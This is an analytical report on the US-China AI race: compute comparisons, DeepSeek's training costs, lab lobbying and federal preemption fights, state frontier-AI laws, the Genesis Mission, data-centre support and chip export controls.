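| Model | Lab | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
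| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored lower. But Grok 4 used about 100 times as much as the model Alibaba released the same month, and their scores are too close to rank reliably. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for the two American models speculative. The figures also leave out the experiments labs run before training, where a rich lab has a further advantage.

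Distillation further complicates the comparison, because a model trained on an American model's outputs benefits indirectly from American compute. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that groups linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It reported a larger campaign in September. As Qi notes, the companies have not confirmed all the details, and nobody can yet say how much capability they gained. If the gain was large, American labs' new defences against copying could widen the gap even with no change in chip supply.

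### What American pressure changed in Beijing

In 2017, five years before Washington introduced sweeping controls on advanced chips, China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set a goal of leading in AI by 2030. It also already favoured open-source software and practical applications. The controls can't have created these priorities, though they may have strengthened them.

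The five-year plans give better evidence of a later change. According to Chorzempa, the 2021 plan mentioned AI six times and the 2026 plan 52 times. Triolo notes that officials wrote the earlier plan before the American controls of 2022 to 2025 and before generative AI became the main field of technological competition. Either event could have made AI a higher priority, so the number of mentions can't show which one mattered.

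The two causes are easier to separate in the content of the 2026 plan. Officials anywhere might have responded to generative AI with programmes for agents, training data and wider adoption. The chip controls better explain the demand for a hardware and software supply that China controls, and Schaefer says they led directly to the new effort to get more work out of existing hardware. Chip restrictions also led Chinese companies to concentrate on "good enough" open models, according to DW, Germany's international broadcaster. Sun similarly argues that when compute is scarce, a company like DeepSeek can reasonably give its models away and compete on efficiency.

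There is much less evidence that American rhetoric changed Beijing's plans. The State Council issued the AI Plus programme about a month after Trump's action plan of July 2025, but ministries would normally need longer to prepare such a broad policy. The plans also don't fit Werner's prediction that Chinese leaders, fearing permanent subjection, would rush to catch up. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted by MIT FutureTech, recalls that five years earlier Chinese policymakers mainly worried about falling too far behind the United States. Many researchers, however, found the 2026 plan confident.

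It is harder to tell whether the plans made Chinese frontier models arrive sooner. Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months up to December 2025, and CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for April 2026, so the AI Plus programme did not visibly help Chinese labs catch up in its first eight months. But the American frontier was moving faster over this period, so Chinese models must also have been improving faster to stay about the same number of months behind.

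State support is one possible reason, but Chinese labs could also learn from American models and published research, and they faced intense competition at home. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. A lab with that many domestic rivals has to improve quickly to keep its customers, regardless of what the five-year plan requires.

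## DeepSeek's 2025 release and the American push to remove AI rules

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones at what looked like a tiny cost. American officials and some labs cited the release as a reason for fewer AI rules, though the Trump administration had already begun removing them.

### What DeepSeek released and what the cost figure left out

DeepSeek released V3, a competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4o, in late December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 could work through a problem in writing before answering, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) explains that anyone could download R1's weights and build on them under a permissive licence, but that DeepSeek did not release the training data.

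The famous cost of less than $6 million belongs to V3, although some press reports attached it to R1. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company multiplied the hours its chips spent on training by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

DeepSeek spent most of those hours on a first stage that took less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Turning V3 into R1 cost far less, roughly $295,000 more at $2 per chip-hour. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a preliminary model and about 80 hours to train R1 itself, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data.

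DeepSeek said the V3 figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also did not cover salaries or the price of owning the chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. He was not certain the reports were true, but if they were, DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of an American lab.

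Amodei also argued that V3 was about as cheap as one should expect. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, and American labs had developed the models that V3 approached about a year earlier. He thought V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, enough to halve the expected cost again. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much to train. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and an eighth of $40 million, for example, is $5 million. Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor, but he accepted that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected savings.

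### How markets, officials and labs reacted

Investors reacted on 27 January, a week after R1 came out and a month after V3. Nvidia lost $593 billion of its market value that day, the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street's history, as Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 3.1 per cent. By then DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's app store, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*.

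The fall in share prices could have slowed American development. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Fortune that investors reasoned it isn't worth paying many times more to be at the frontier if a close follower can capture most of the gains. Amodei argued instead that when training becomes more efficient, labs spend just as much and build a better model, so he expected American labs to soon use DeepSeek's methods in their own multi-billion-dollar training runs. The later growth in spending on data centres fits his prediction better.

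President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries" on the day of the sell-off, but also said that cheaper AI could be a net positive for the United States (Nolan, 2025). David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then his AI adviser, claimed that R1 proved Trump right to rescind President Biden's AI safety rules. Sacks said the rules had held back American companies while China had nothing similar. But Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. DeepSeek gave the administration a new argument for a decision it had already made. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, and signed his own on 23 January, four days before the sell-off.

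Only one leading lab publicly said that it would move faster. Late on 27 January, OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 impressive and added, "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at the end of that week. But Altman had said on 17 January, before R1's release, that o3-mini would launch in a couple of weeks (Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon*). *Reasoning in High Gear* reports that OpenAI maintained the model came out on its original schedule. A research agent called deep research followed within days. OpenAI may have brought that release forward, but it had not previously given a date to compare. Even if Altman kept his promise, releasing a finished model a few weeks early would not mean that OpenAI had built it faster.

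### What three labs asked the White House for

In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI action plan. It had received 8,755 comments by the mid-March deadline, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted faster approval of power lines and more use of AI in government, but they disagreed about AI rules.

OpenAI (2025) relied the most on competition with China to make its case. It described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", the same date as the goal in China's 2017 plan. It also said DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, although it rated R1's reasoning as no better than that of several American models.

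OpenAI used this threat to argue for preemption, which means overriding state laws with federal law. State legislatures had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. OpenAI argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so every rule would benefit China. In return for relief from state rules, companies would work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". OpenAI's example of a state rule to override was California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier model safety that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. OpenAI also argued that copyright limits on training data would handicap only American companies, because Chinese labs probably had access to the same books and articles.

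In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google also asked for preemption for frontier models and copyright exceptions for AI training. It described "a global AI competition" whose outcome policy would decide, but it hardly mentioned China, and did so mainly in a passage on patents. Google, which sells cloud computing around the world, complained that Biden's last chip export rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers.

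Anthropic (2025) used China to argue for more government involvement. When it tested R1, the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious purpose was obvious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be dangerous, but concluded that the government needed to be able to test future models, foreign or American. It wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body Biden had created. It also said that if evidence showed critical risks to national security, the law should require developers "like Anthropic" to test for them.

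| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Override those on frontier model security for companies that join a federal partnership | Override those on frontier models | No request to override them |
| Federal safety testing | Voluntary | Shared standards, developed with industry | Government testing, compulsory if evidence shows critical risks |
| Chip exports | Fewer limits for friendly countries, a ban for China | Fewer burdens on cloud providers | Tighter limits |
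| Role of China in the argument | A close rival that gains from American rules | An unnamed competitor, for the most part | A rival that could obtain chips or steal models |

The labs started from the same rivalry but reached different conclusions, so the rivalry alone cannot explain what they wanted. Werner's suspicion that labs use China to avoid regulation fits OpenAI's submission well but Anthropic's poorly, since Anthropic offered to accept a new duty. Tighter chip controls would, however, also have weakened Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

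### From executive orders to preemption

Biden's October 2023 order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. Trump ended that requirement when he revoked the order. His replacement order gave the labs no new rights or money.

At an AI summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for military and surveillance purposes. OpenAI and Google quoted the speech approvingly in their submissions a month later.

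On 22 May the House of Representatives went much further, passing a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models or systems. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. Hung (2026) points out that ordinary preemption overrides state laws that conflict with federal ones, whereas this clause would have blocked state laws even where no federal rule existed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz voted for removal once a compromise had collapsed. Still, not enough Republicans accepted the race with China as a reason to take power away from their own states.

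The White House published its AI Action Plan three weeks later. Congress had not passed a law, so the plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding. The plan gave each lab part of what it wanted. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed faster permits and stronger safety testing, and said that many of the recommendations reflected the company's submission. Anthropic still wanted strict chip controls and a federal transparency standard.

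Lobbying resumed within a month. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress after five states passed significant AI laws. In September the White House science office, OSTP (2025), asked companies and the public which federal rules hindered AI. A second attempt to preempt state AI laws failed in December, when Republican leaders could not get it into the annual defence bill.

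Trump responded that month with an executive order against state AI laws. It relied on lawsuits by the Justice Department, reviews by the Commerce Department and a proposal for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order could not itself preempt state laws because only Congress can do that, as OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote in March. The Justice Department can challenge a law in court, but the law normally stays in force until a judge blocks it.

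### The laws that states passed anyway

States introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145 of them, according to AllMind, a news service for investors. Most did not concern frontier models, but three states passed laws that did.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). In July 2026, seven months after Trump's order, Illinois's SB 315 became the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting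 in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

None of the three states requires a lab to get a licence before training a model. Their laws mostly require labs to document their practices and report problems, which leading labs already did to some extent. Supporters of deregulation failed to stop state laws, but the laws that passed were mild.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft allowed the government to block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It did not require model evaluators to be licensed. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, which Anthropic had not requested in March 2025. The company said that this wording was "not precise enough"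 and that it would rewrite it (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). By then the dispute had moved from OpenAI's voluntary partnership to how strong a federal power to stop a model should be.

### Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this belief depends on three assumptions and that all three are false.

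The first is that a brief speedup creates a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A percentage gap can't be converted into months of lead, but Chinese models have generally followed American ones within a year, so a few months gained by dropping a rule would probably not last.

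Abiri also disputes the assumption that regulation slows innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and companies report that good internal governance makes development smoother. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental law. One review of that research found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead companies to invent cleaner technology. The comparison with AI is limited because a lab may gain nothing from filing an incident report, while a carmaker that invents a cleaner engine has a better product to sell.

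The last assumption is that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri expects the reverse: more cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. If each country drops its rules because the other might, both end up exposed to the same dangers. This is his most important argument, because even if regulation did slow labs down, a country that dropped its rules could get ahead and still be worse off.

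The blogger Scott Alexander accepts the race and asks how much of the lead safety rules would actually cost. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he starts from an American advantage of about ten to one in total compute, which he considers worth one to two years. His estimate of the cost of rules has four steps:

1. METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, have annual budgets that he puts at about $5 million and $15 million. A lab that pays higher salaries might spend $25 million on similar work.
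2. He guessed that training GPT-6, then still in the future, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would add at most about a thousandth to that.
3. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1 per cent.
4. The next demands of safety advocates, such as outside audits and devices that report a chip's location, might add another 1 per cent.

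An American model that would have used ten times as much compute as China's best would therefore use about 9.8 times as much. The loss in time is tiny. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and each equal percentage increase in compute buys an equal amount of time, then:

time lost = (log 1.02 ÷ log 10) × 1 to 2 years ≈ 3 to 6 days

The estimate is rough and depends heavily on Alexander's guess about what GPT-6 would cost to train. If the training run cost a tenth as much as he supposed, the same tests would take up ten times the share of the budget, and rules might add 10 per cent or more. By the same formula, a 10 per cent increase would cause a delay of two to four weeks. That is no longer trivial, but it is much shorter than the seven months by which Chinese models trailed on average up to the end of 2025.

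Alexander adds that some safety rules could help the United States stay ahead. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to disclose how they protect the weights of unreleased models, and better protection makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal them. He also thinks selling advanced chips to China would shrink the lead far more than any safety law. Sacks, who opposed safety rules because of the race, was also sceptical of chip controls.

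### The case for preemption

Supporters of preemption worry more about the differences between state laws than about any one law. A lab trains a model once and offers it in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), of the International Center for Law & Economics, want Congress to override state laws on how companies design, train and validate models. They cite as a precedent the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stops states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. The centre receives money from companies on several sides of these debates. Still, the comparison points to a real problem, because an airline could hardly operate under fifty sets of fare rules. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) similarly warned that fifty different safety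 standards would raise costs and discourage investment.

The best example comes from Colorado. Its 2024 law requires organisations that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to check each year for discrimination. Colorado's legislators voted to delay the law because of its cost and confusing wording. After signing the law, Governor Jared Polis asked Congress to override such laws and even supported a moratorium, according to *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. His support is significant because, as a Democrat, he had no partisan reason to help the Trump administration.

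Alexander agrees that Colorado's law could do harm. It falls on schools, small businesses and hospitals, which can't absorb legal costs as easily as OpenAI can, and some might never adopt AI. This would matter if, as Chinese plans suggest, Beijing hopes to gain most from widespread use of AI. But OpenAI and Google asked for safety duties to be removed from the few companies that train frontier models, and the argument supports that much less than it supports removing rules on the use of AI.

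Delay is a stronger objection to AI rules than cost. Alexander's percentages would mean little if a future law made a lab wait three months for an auditor or a court, because the lab couldn't recover that time by spending more. No law passed so far does this, but Illinois has not yet begun its audits, and supporters of preemption can reasonably fear that mild rules will lead to stricter ones.

### Whether the push made AI come sooner

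The first year of California's SB 53 offers a rough test of whether AI rules threaten the American lead. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, has been subject to the law since January 2026. That same year, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The law might have slowed Anthropic a little, and nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without the law. But a burden heavy enough to lose the country its lead should have slowed Anthropic visibly, and no such slowdown appeared.

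There is equally little sign that removing rules sped labs up. The main federal rule removed was the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order, and it had not required labs to wait for approval. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month after Trump revoked the order, and still tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. The company had its own reasons to run such tests, including its safety policy and its reputation with customers.

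The push may have had more effect on laws that never passed. State legislators who feared a lawsuit, a loss of federal money or the charge of helping China may have settled for disclosure rules instead of requiring approval before release. But domestic politics could also explain their caution. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which technology companies had lobbied against, about four months before R1 became widely known.

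## The Genesis Mission and federal help with power, land and computing

Besides removing rules, the Trump administration has tried to speed up AI by organising research and helping companies build data centres. Its best-known programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The mission's purpose is to use AI in science, though Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb.

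### What the order sets up

The Department of Energy leads the mission because it runs 17 national laboratories, which hold decades of experimental data. In November 2025 it also had the world's three fastest supercomputers, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Trump told the department to connect these resources in an "American Science and Security Platform" (White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). Scientists would use it to train models on federal data, and AI agents would test hypotheses, automate research and help run robotic laboratories. The aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*, 2025).

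The order set deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it:

- **60 days:** list at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance.
- **90 days:** identify the computing that federal agencies and companies could provide.
- **120 days:** choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more.
- **240 days:** review the laboratories' ability to run experiments under AI direction.
- **270 days (21 August 2026):** try to show the platform working on at least one challenge.

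The challenges had to cover six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. None of these fields is about making general-purpose AI more capable. Semiconductor research could give labs better chips, but designing and manufacturing a new chip takes years.

The department announced 26 challenges in February 2026 and raised the number to 33 in July, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). It presented the platform on 22 July, a month before the last deadline, in a pre-recorded video that slightly disappointed some of the audience (FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, 2026). The video showed how scientists could choose a frontier model and start using it without going through government purchasing. This helps spread the use of frontier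 models but does little to help labs build better ones.

### Who pays for the mission

Trump's order committed no money (McKenzie, *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*, 2025). In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced the first $320 million, drawn from that year's tax law and other funds Congress had already approved (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). The money pays for a cloud service to share models and data, a consortium to develop scientific models, 14 robotics and automation projects, and 37 smaller awards.

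In July 2026 officials chose another 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications and allocated them $250 million. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to an Idaho National Laboratory project to design, license and build nuclear reactors faster. In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, for work such as designing enzymes and running particle accelerators (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The three announcements total about $730 million.

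In July the administration announced a much higher headline figure of "more than $5 billion" in commitments from over 15 agencies, but gave no breakdown (White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Dahlkamp (2026), in *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*, saw the announcement as part of an effort to redirect federal science spending towards AI.

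The budget request for 2027 supports that reading. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new office that oversees Genesis and proposed cutting the department's existing Office of Science by $1.11 billion. Total spending under the official responsible for both would rise by only $116 million. Biological and environmental research would lose more than half its budget. The House spending bill gave the new office nothing and increased funding for the Office of Science. Even so, Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, said that the bill supported the mission itself (FASEB's *Washington Update*).

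Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research money to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). But he has said that Congress must spend more on science and write the mission into law if it is to last (Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

Companies have promised more than the department has awarded. Twenty-four organisations, nearly all of them companies, signed memorandums of understanding in December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia (Department of Energy, 2025, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). They had either expressed interest in the mission or already had projects with the department. In October 2026, eleven companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools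 and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

Genesis is therefore a poor example of a government subsidising frontier labs. The labs may gain expert users, goodwill in Washington and, later, access to scientific data. But any computing time they give to scientists is time they can't use to train their own models.

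### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

In November 2024, a year before Genesis, a congressional commission (the USCC) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. That goal was much closer to the frontier labs' goal than Genesis's was.

| | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | Faster scientific research | AGI before any rival |
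| Cost | About $2 billion then, over $30 billion in today's money | About $730 million in awards in the first year | No figure |
| Secrecy | Hidden from the public and most of Congress | Publicly announced, with restricted access to sensitive data | Not specified |
| Ownership | Government owned the main plants and the bombs | Companies supply their own models, and officials set rules for joint inventions | Private companies would work under federal contracts |

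The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American economic output in its most expensive year, a share that would be more than $100 billion today. Its managers also controlled the country's only bomb programme, so they could decide how fast the work went, whereas Gil cannot decide how fast OpenAI or Anthropic works.

The Genesis Mission also differs from the Manhattan Project in secrecy. Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler wrote in *Science*, the day after the launch, that scientists using AI should open their data, methods and code to public scrutiny. Some of the mission's work will still be secret, because its challenges include designing parts for nuclear weapons. Trump also ordered strict vetting of anyone who uses the platform. The strongest link between the two is historical, since several of the national laboratories began as Manhattan Project sites.

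The commission's proposal might have made labs move faster. The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, which could have borrowed against that guaranteed income. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, its highest priority for purchases. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others, so a lab could have received chips or electrical transformers sooner.

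Congress did not adopt the commission's idea. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in 2025 that China would not just wait while the United States built a decisive advantage, and might sabotage the project. The commission also assumed that China was racing towards AGI, which is doubtful because Beijing's plans barely mention that goal.

### Permits, land and electricity

Federal help with construction is more relevant to the labs than Genesis, because they need data centres to house their chips. In one of his July 2025 orders, Trump told agencies to speed up permits for data centres that would use more than 100 megawatts or cost at least $500 million. He told them to exempt more projects from full environmental review and open federal land to developers.

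The order has limited reach because most data centres are on private land, where local governments decide on zoning and utilities arrange the grid connection. Federal environmental review usually applies only if a project needs federal land, federal money or a federal permit, such as one to fill in a wetland. Speeding up that review does little for a developer who is waiting for a county planning board or a new substation.

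President Biden began the offer of federal land in January 2025, when he ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease sites for AI data centres. Trump revoked that order but kept the idea. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It hoped to have data centres operating there by the end of 2027. On that schedule, the sites can't have sped up AI development in 2025 or 2026.

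The department has also used emergency powers over electricity. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run in situations such as war or an energy shortage. Since May 2025 Secretary Chris Wright has used it to keep coal plants open past their planned closing dates, starting with the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan. Each order lasts up to 90 days, and Wright has renewed them repeatedly. Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, put the net cost at $80 million by the end of September 2025.

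Keeping an old plant open leaves more electricity on the grid, which makes it easier for a utility to accept a large new customer. But it doesn't reserve that electricity for a data centre or build a power line to one. The orders may have prevented some delays, though it would be hard to name a model that came out sooner because of them.

Rising electricity bills have turned many voters against data centres. In March 2026, companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centres need. The pledge is voluntary, and state regulators still decide most of what households pay. It adds to the companies' costs, but a gas power plant costs a few billion dollars per gigawatt, while an AI data centre of that size costs tens of billions. A lab that has chips but lacks the electricity to run them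 would gladly pay the extra cost. The pledge could also speed up construction if it reduces local opposition.

Some labs were already building quickly without this help. In 2024 xAI opened its first large data centre in Memphis after 122 days of work, using on-site gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power. In January 2025 Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion of private money on data centres. Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had started the year before.

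### Loan guarantees and equity stakes

If the government guarantees a loan, taxpayers repay the lender when the borrower can't. Lenders therefore accept a lower interest rate and may finance projects they would otherwise refuse. Cutting the rate on a $10 billion loan by two percentage points saves the borrower $200 million in the first year. But companies may build more than they can pay for, because taxpayers would bear part of the loss.

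Trump's July 2025 order on data centres told the Commerce Department to offer financial support, which could include loans and guarantees. The idea became controversial that November, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help pay for AI infrastructure. She soon withdrew the remark. Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

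OpenAI still wanted some public support. A few weeks earlier, it had asked the White House to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. It had also asked for grants, loans and guarantees for American companies that make equipment for the industry. Altman defended support for chip factories, saying it was different from guaranteeing a single lab's debts.

In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation Energy $1 billion to help reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which will supply Microsoft. Constellation and Microsoft had announced the project 14 months earlier, so the loan lowered its cost but did not start it. Constellation expected the reactor to restart in 2027.

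The government has also bought shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. The deal therefore gave Intel less than $8.9 billion in new money, and Intel makes chips, not frontier models. Trump's Genesis order does not provide for government stakes in AI labs. Such a stake would give the officials who decide how strictly to test a lab's models a financial interest in its growth.

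### Public and private spending

Private spending is far larger than anything the government has offered. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, about $770 million a week, the $730 million in Genesis awards would have covered less than a week of Anthropic's spending, and the full $5 billion less than seven weeks. The industry as a whole spends tens of billions of dollars a quarter on AI chips, not counting the buildings that house them (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*).

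This comparison leaves out help that doesn't appear in a budget, such as faster permits. If such help mattered a lot, it might show up in the growth of the world's computing capacity.

On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of how fast that capacity is growing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. The slower rate still adds more capacity each year because it starts from a much larger base. For example, sixfold growth from 1 unit adds 5 units, while 2.5-fold growth from 6 units adds 9.

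The slowdown is consistent with the claim that government help sped things up. Epoch AI attributes the 2023 figure to a surge in demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, led by Nvidia's new H100 chip, and growth was likely to fall after such a jump whatever the government did. Growth had already fallen before Trump returned to office, so his policies can't have caused the drop, and it might have fallen further without them.

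A modest effect would be too small to see in these figures. Suppose federal help had raised quarterly chip sales by 10 per cent over two years. Without it, annual growth would have been:

2.5 ÷ √1.1 ≈ 2.4

The estimate is not precise enough to distinguish growth of 2.4-fold a year from 2.5-fold. For example, Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown since 2024 but could not rule out chance or a lull between generations of chips. At 2.5-fold a year, sales rise by 10 per cent in about five weeks, so the help would have brought each level of sales forward by only about five weeks.

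Chip sales are also an indirect measure of the effect of permits and power lines. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so faster permits in Texas can't raise world sales until factories produce more. They may only draw chips to Texas that would otherwise have gone to another country. The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 per cent (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Cheap energy, rich technology companies and export controls could all help explain that gap.

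Electricity affects a later step, when a company switches on chips it has already bought. A better test would compare how long chips sit unused for lack of power at sites with federal help and at similar sites without it. The four Energy Department sites could provide such a comparison once they open.

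## Export controls on chips and on AI technology

The federal government helps with land and electricity so that American labs can get chips running sooner, and it uses export controls to keep the same chips from Chinese labs. It has tightened and loosened those controls several times since October 2022. In October 2026, China proposed controls on its own AI technology.

### How the American controls work

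The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. A company that wants to sell a listed chip or machine to a Chinese buyer needs a licence, and for the most advanced items BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it will normally refuse. The controls also cover chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can't legally hire the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to produce its best designs. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that sellers also need a licence to supply a subsidiary in another country if its parent company has its headquarters in China.

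BIS rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The first rule, in October 2022, barred chips as capable as Nvidia's 2020 A100. Its criteria included how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had overrated connection speed as a bottleneck. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole with limits based on total performance and on performance relative to a chip's size.

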